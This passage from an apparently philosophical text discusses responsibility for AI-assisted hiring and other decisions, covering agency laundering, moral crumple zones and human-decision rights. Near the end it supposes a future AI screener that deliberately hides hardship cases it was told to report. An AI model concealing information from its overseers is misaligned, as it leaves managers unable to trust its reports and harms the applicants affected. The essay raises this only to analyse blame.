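The recruiter in the table is the least responsible, because she never made a decision about this applicant. Her responsibility changes if the software only recommends a rejection and she has to confirm it. Babushkina, a philosopher at the University of Twente, argues that a person who decides with the help of an AI system has a duty to examine their reasons for believing its output. In her example, a program estimates how likely it is that an animal you can't see is a dog, and you have to decide whether to take it home to your family. The makers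 report a high success rate. You don't know that the program recognizes wolves by the snow in the background, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow.

A recruiter may be in a similar position if the vendor's accuracy figure comes mostly from people with unbroken careers. The figure gives her a reason to trust the recommendation in ordinary cases, but not for an applicant who has been away from work for 18 months. Babushkina holds that people who rely on such output remain responsible unless someone has deceived or forced them, because they are free and able to look for relevant information. That is a reasonable demand on a manager who has months to choose a system, but much less reasonable for a recruiter who has a minute for each file and no access to the vendor's tests.

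### Agency laundering

People can also make it look as if responsibility lies somewhere else. Rubel and colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for one way of doing this, by analogy with criminals who mix illegal money with the takings of an honest business. In their invented example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it. To avoid a quarrel, she appoints a committee whose members she knows will vote to abolish it, and then tells the people who protest that it was the committee's decision. In general, someone launders their agency when all of the following are true:

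1. They are morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. They give another person, group or process a part in causing what happens there.
3. They present it as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how much they themselves caused.
5. As a result, they do not properly account for things for which they are responsible.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the head of department had appointed the same committee because she believed in democratic decisions, she would have to explain why she appointed it, but she would not be hiding anything.

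Rubel and colleagues describe a case in Houston, where the school district used software called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The software calculated teachers' scores from pupils' test results. The district defended it as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but pupils' progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it. In 2014 the American Statistical Association said most studies had found that teachers had only a marginal effect on such test scores. Teachers also could not easily challenge a score, because recalculating one meant recalculating all of them. The district told the teachers it dismissed that they were ineffective. This was probably untrue of many of them, so the district gave them a faulty account of its decision.

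The hypothetical employer would do the same if it told the applicant that an objective system had found stronger candidates. The system would appear neutral, and the applicant would not learn that the company chose to copy its past recruiters and set the cut-off itself. If a manager told her about the penalty for gaps and where it came from, the company would not be laundering anything, although the penalty might still be unfair.

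Rubel and colleagues add that claiming a responsibility gap can itself be a form of laundering. If the maker of the toy in Matthias's example said that nobody could have predicted what it would learn, parents might stop asking why the company sold it without testing whether it could knock over a small child. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether real gaps exist, but before accepting a claim that there is one, we should look at the earlier decisions to build, sell and use the machine.

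Rubel and colleagues also describe a use of software that they do not consider laundering. A Wisconsin judge referred to a computer's risk score when sentencing a man named Loomis. The state's supreme court allowed this because the judge had independent reasons for the sentence, but it barred courts from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Under the ruling, the judge is formally responsible, but they concede that he may have been finding his own reasons for a conclusion the score had already suggested. The hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues makes this worry more serious, because participants followed biased recommendations even when they had a low opinion of the recommendations.

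### The moral crumple zone

When a complex system fails, responsibility can also fall on a person who had only limited control over it. Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone." The front of a car crumples in a crash and absorbs force that would otherwise reach the people inside. In the same way, the person absorbs blame that would otherwise reach the system or the organization behind it.

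Suppose the employer requires a recruiter to approve every rejection and gives her 300 in a four-hour afternoon, which leaves her at most 48 seconds for each. When a rejected applicant complains, the company replies that a trained member of staff reviewed the file. The recruiter did contribute to the rejection, and her name is on it, but nobody could have checked 300 files properly in that time. Ben Wagner, whom Rubel and colleagues also discuss, lists other signs that a person's role is mostly for show, such as fatigue and a lack of training or experience.

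Agency laundering is when a powerful person or organization hides behind a process. A moral crumple zone is when a person with little power takes the blame for one. The two can happen together, because an employer can hide behind a recruiter as easily as behind software. But it would be fair to blame a recruiter for approving everything without looking if she had ten minutes for each file, the authority to overrule the software, and a colleague's warning about the penalty for gaps.

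### Decisions that call for a person

Even if a company is honest about its part and blames nobody unfairly, people may still object to leaving a decision to a machine that does not understand what is at stake. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Susienka argues that some decisions must be made by a person, even if a machine would decide the same way. Her examples are a judge passing sentence and a doctor deciding on a patient's treatment.

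Susienka bases her argument on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people deserve simply as moral agents. When a court sends someone to prison for life, the person who makes the decision and tells the defendant should appreciate what it means for that particular life. She calls this "bearing the moral weight". Someone who only passes on a computer's result does not bear it, and the computer can't, because in her view it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. She adds that people who stop making such decisions harm their own dignity, because they gradually lose the ability to make them and the habit of asking whether the rules are right.

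One reply is that a more accurate system may treat people better. If doctors wrongly refuse 80 of 1,000 patients entitled to a treatment, and a machine would wrongly refuse 50, then 30 more patients would get the treatment with the machine. Those 30 might not feel that the doctors' mistakes had respected their dignity. A person may also decide without appreciating what the decision does, as when a tired official rejects a claim in 48 seconds and feels its moral weight no more than a computer does.

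Susienka concedes that a machine may sometimes be the best option overall, and that someone who has suffered from biased officials might reasonably prefer one. But she claims that something is lost even then. She wants public debate to determine when people should have a right to a human decision.

Her case is weakest where she objects that a machine judges people by statistics about others and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A good doctor also relies on how earlier patients with the same illness responded to a drug. Patients can fairly demand that the doctor also consider what makes them different from those earlier patients, but a score model can do this only if it has a field for the difference.

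The argument also fits some kinds of screening better than others. Susienka concentrates on people who already have duties to each other because of their roles, such as a doctor and her patient. A benefits agency has a similar duty to the people who depend on it, so there is a strong case that a person should decide whether to accuse someone of fraud. An employer has no such relationship with a stranger who sends in a resume. An employer with thousands of applications for a few jobs may do more for applicants by rejecting them accurately and explaining why than by having a recruiter glance at every file.

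### If the system did understand

A future language-model screener might be partly responsible for a rejection if it understood what the rejection would do to the applicant and why that mattered, and could act on this understanding. Porter thinks that no current system is a moral agent, but that a future one could bear a very small share of responsibility if it developed genuine concern for others. She compares such a system to a human delegate, who sometimes shares responsibility with the person who assigned the task.

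It would not follow that anyone else was less responsible. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who denies that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices for everyone when more people share it. Neither of the two snipers in Beckers's example could excuse himself by saying that the other had also fired. The managers at the invented employer chose the target variable and cut-off, and they would have to justify those choices whether or not the screener understood them. Kiener allows that a person's degree of responsibility may depend on how much she contributed, but a screener could contribute just as much without understanding anything.

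An employer could even bear more responsibility if its screener understood what its decisions do to people. A manager could ask the screener how its rejections were affecting carers. If it told her that many were giving up their professions, she could no longer say she had not known. If she never asked, her ignorance would be harder to excuse than it is with a score model that can't answer questions.

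The manager might deserve less blame, or none, if the screener deceived her. Suppose the company had good evidence that the screener was honest, told it to report cases of hardship, and let it hold a file until a recruiter had read it. If the screener then deliberately concealed such cases, the manager would be in much the same position as someone whose trusted colleague had lied to her. The company would still owe the rejected applicants an explanation, and it would have to pay any compensation, since the screener has no money.

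Most employers would probably not give a screener that much freedom. If its instructions gave it no permitted way to prevent a harm it understood, the people who wrote them would be responsible for that.

Susienka raises a further doubt about handing decisions even to a machine that could bear their moral weight. A doctor has duties to her patient because she is his doctor, and the machine would not have the same relationship with him. The patient could accept that the machine fully understood his situation and still expect his doctor to make the decision and tell him about it.
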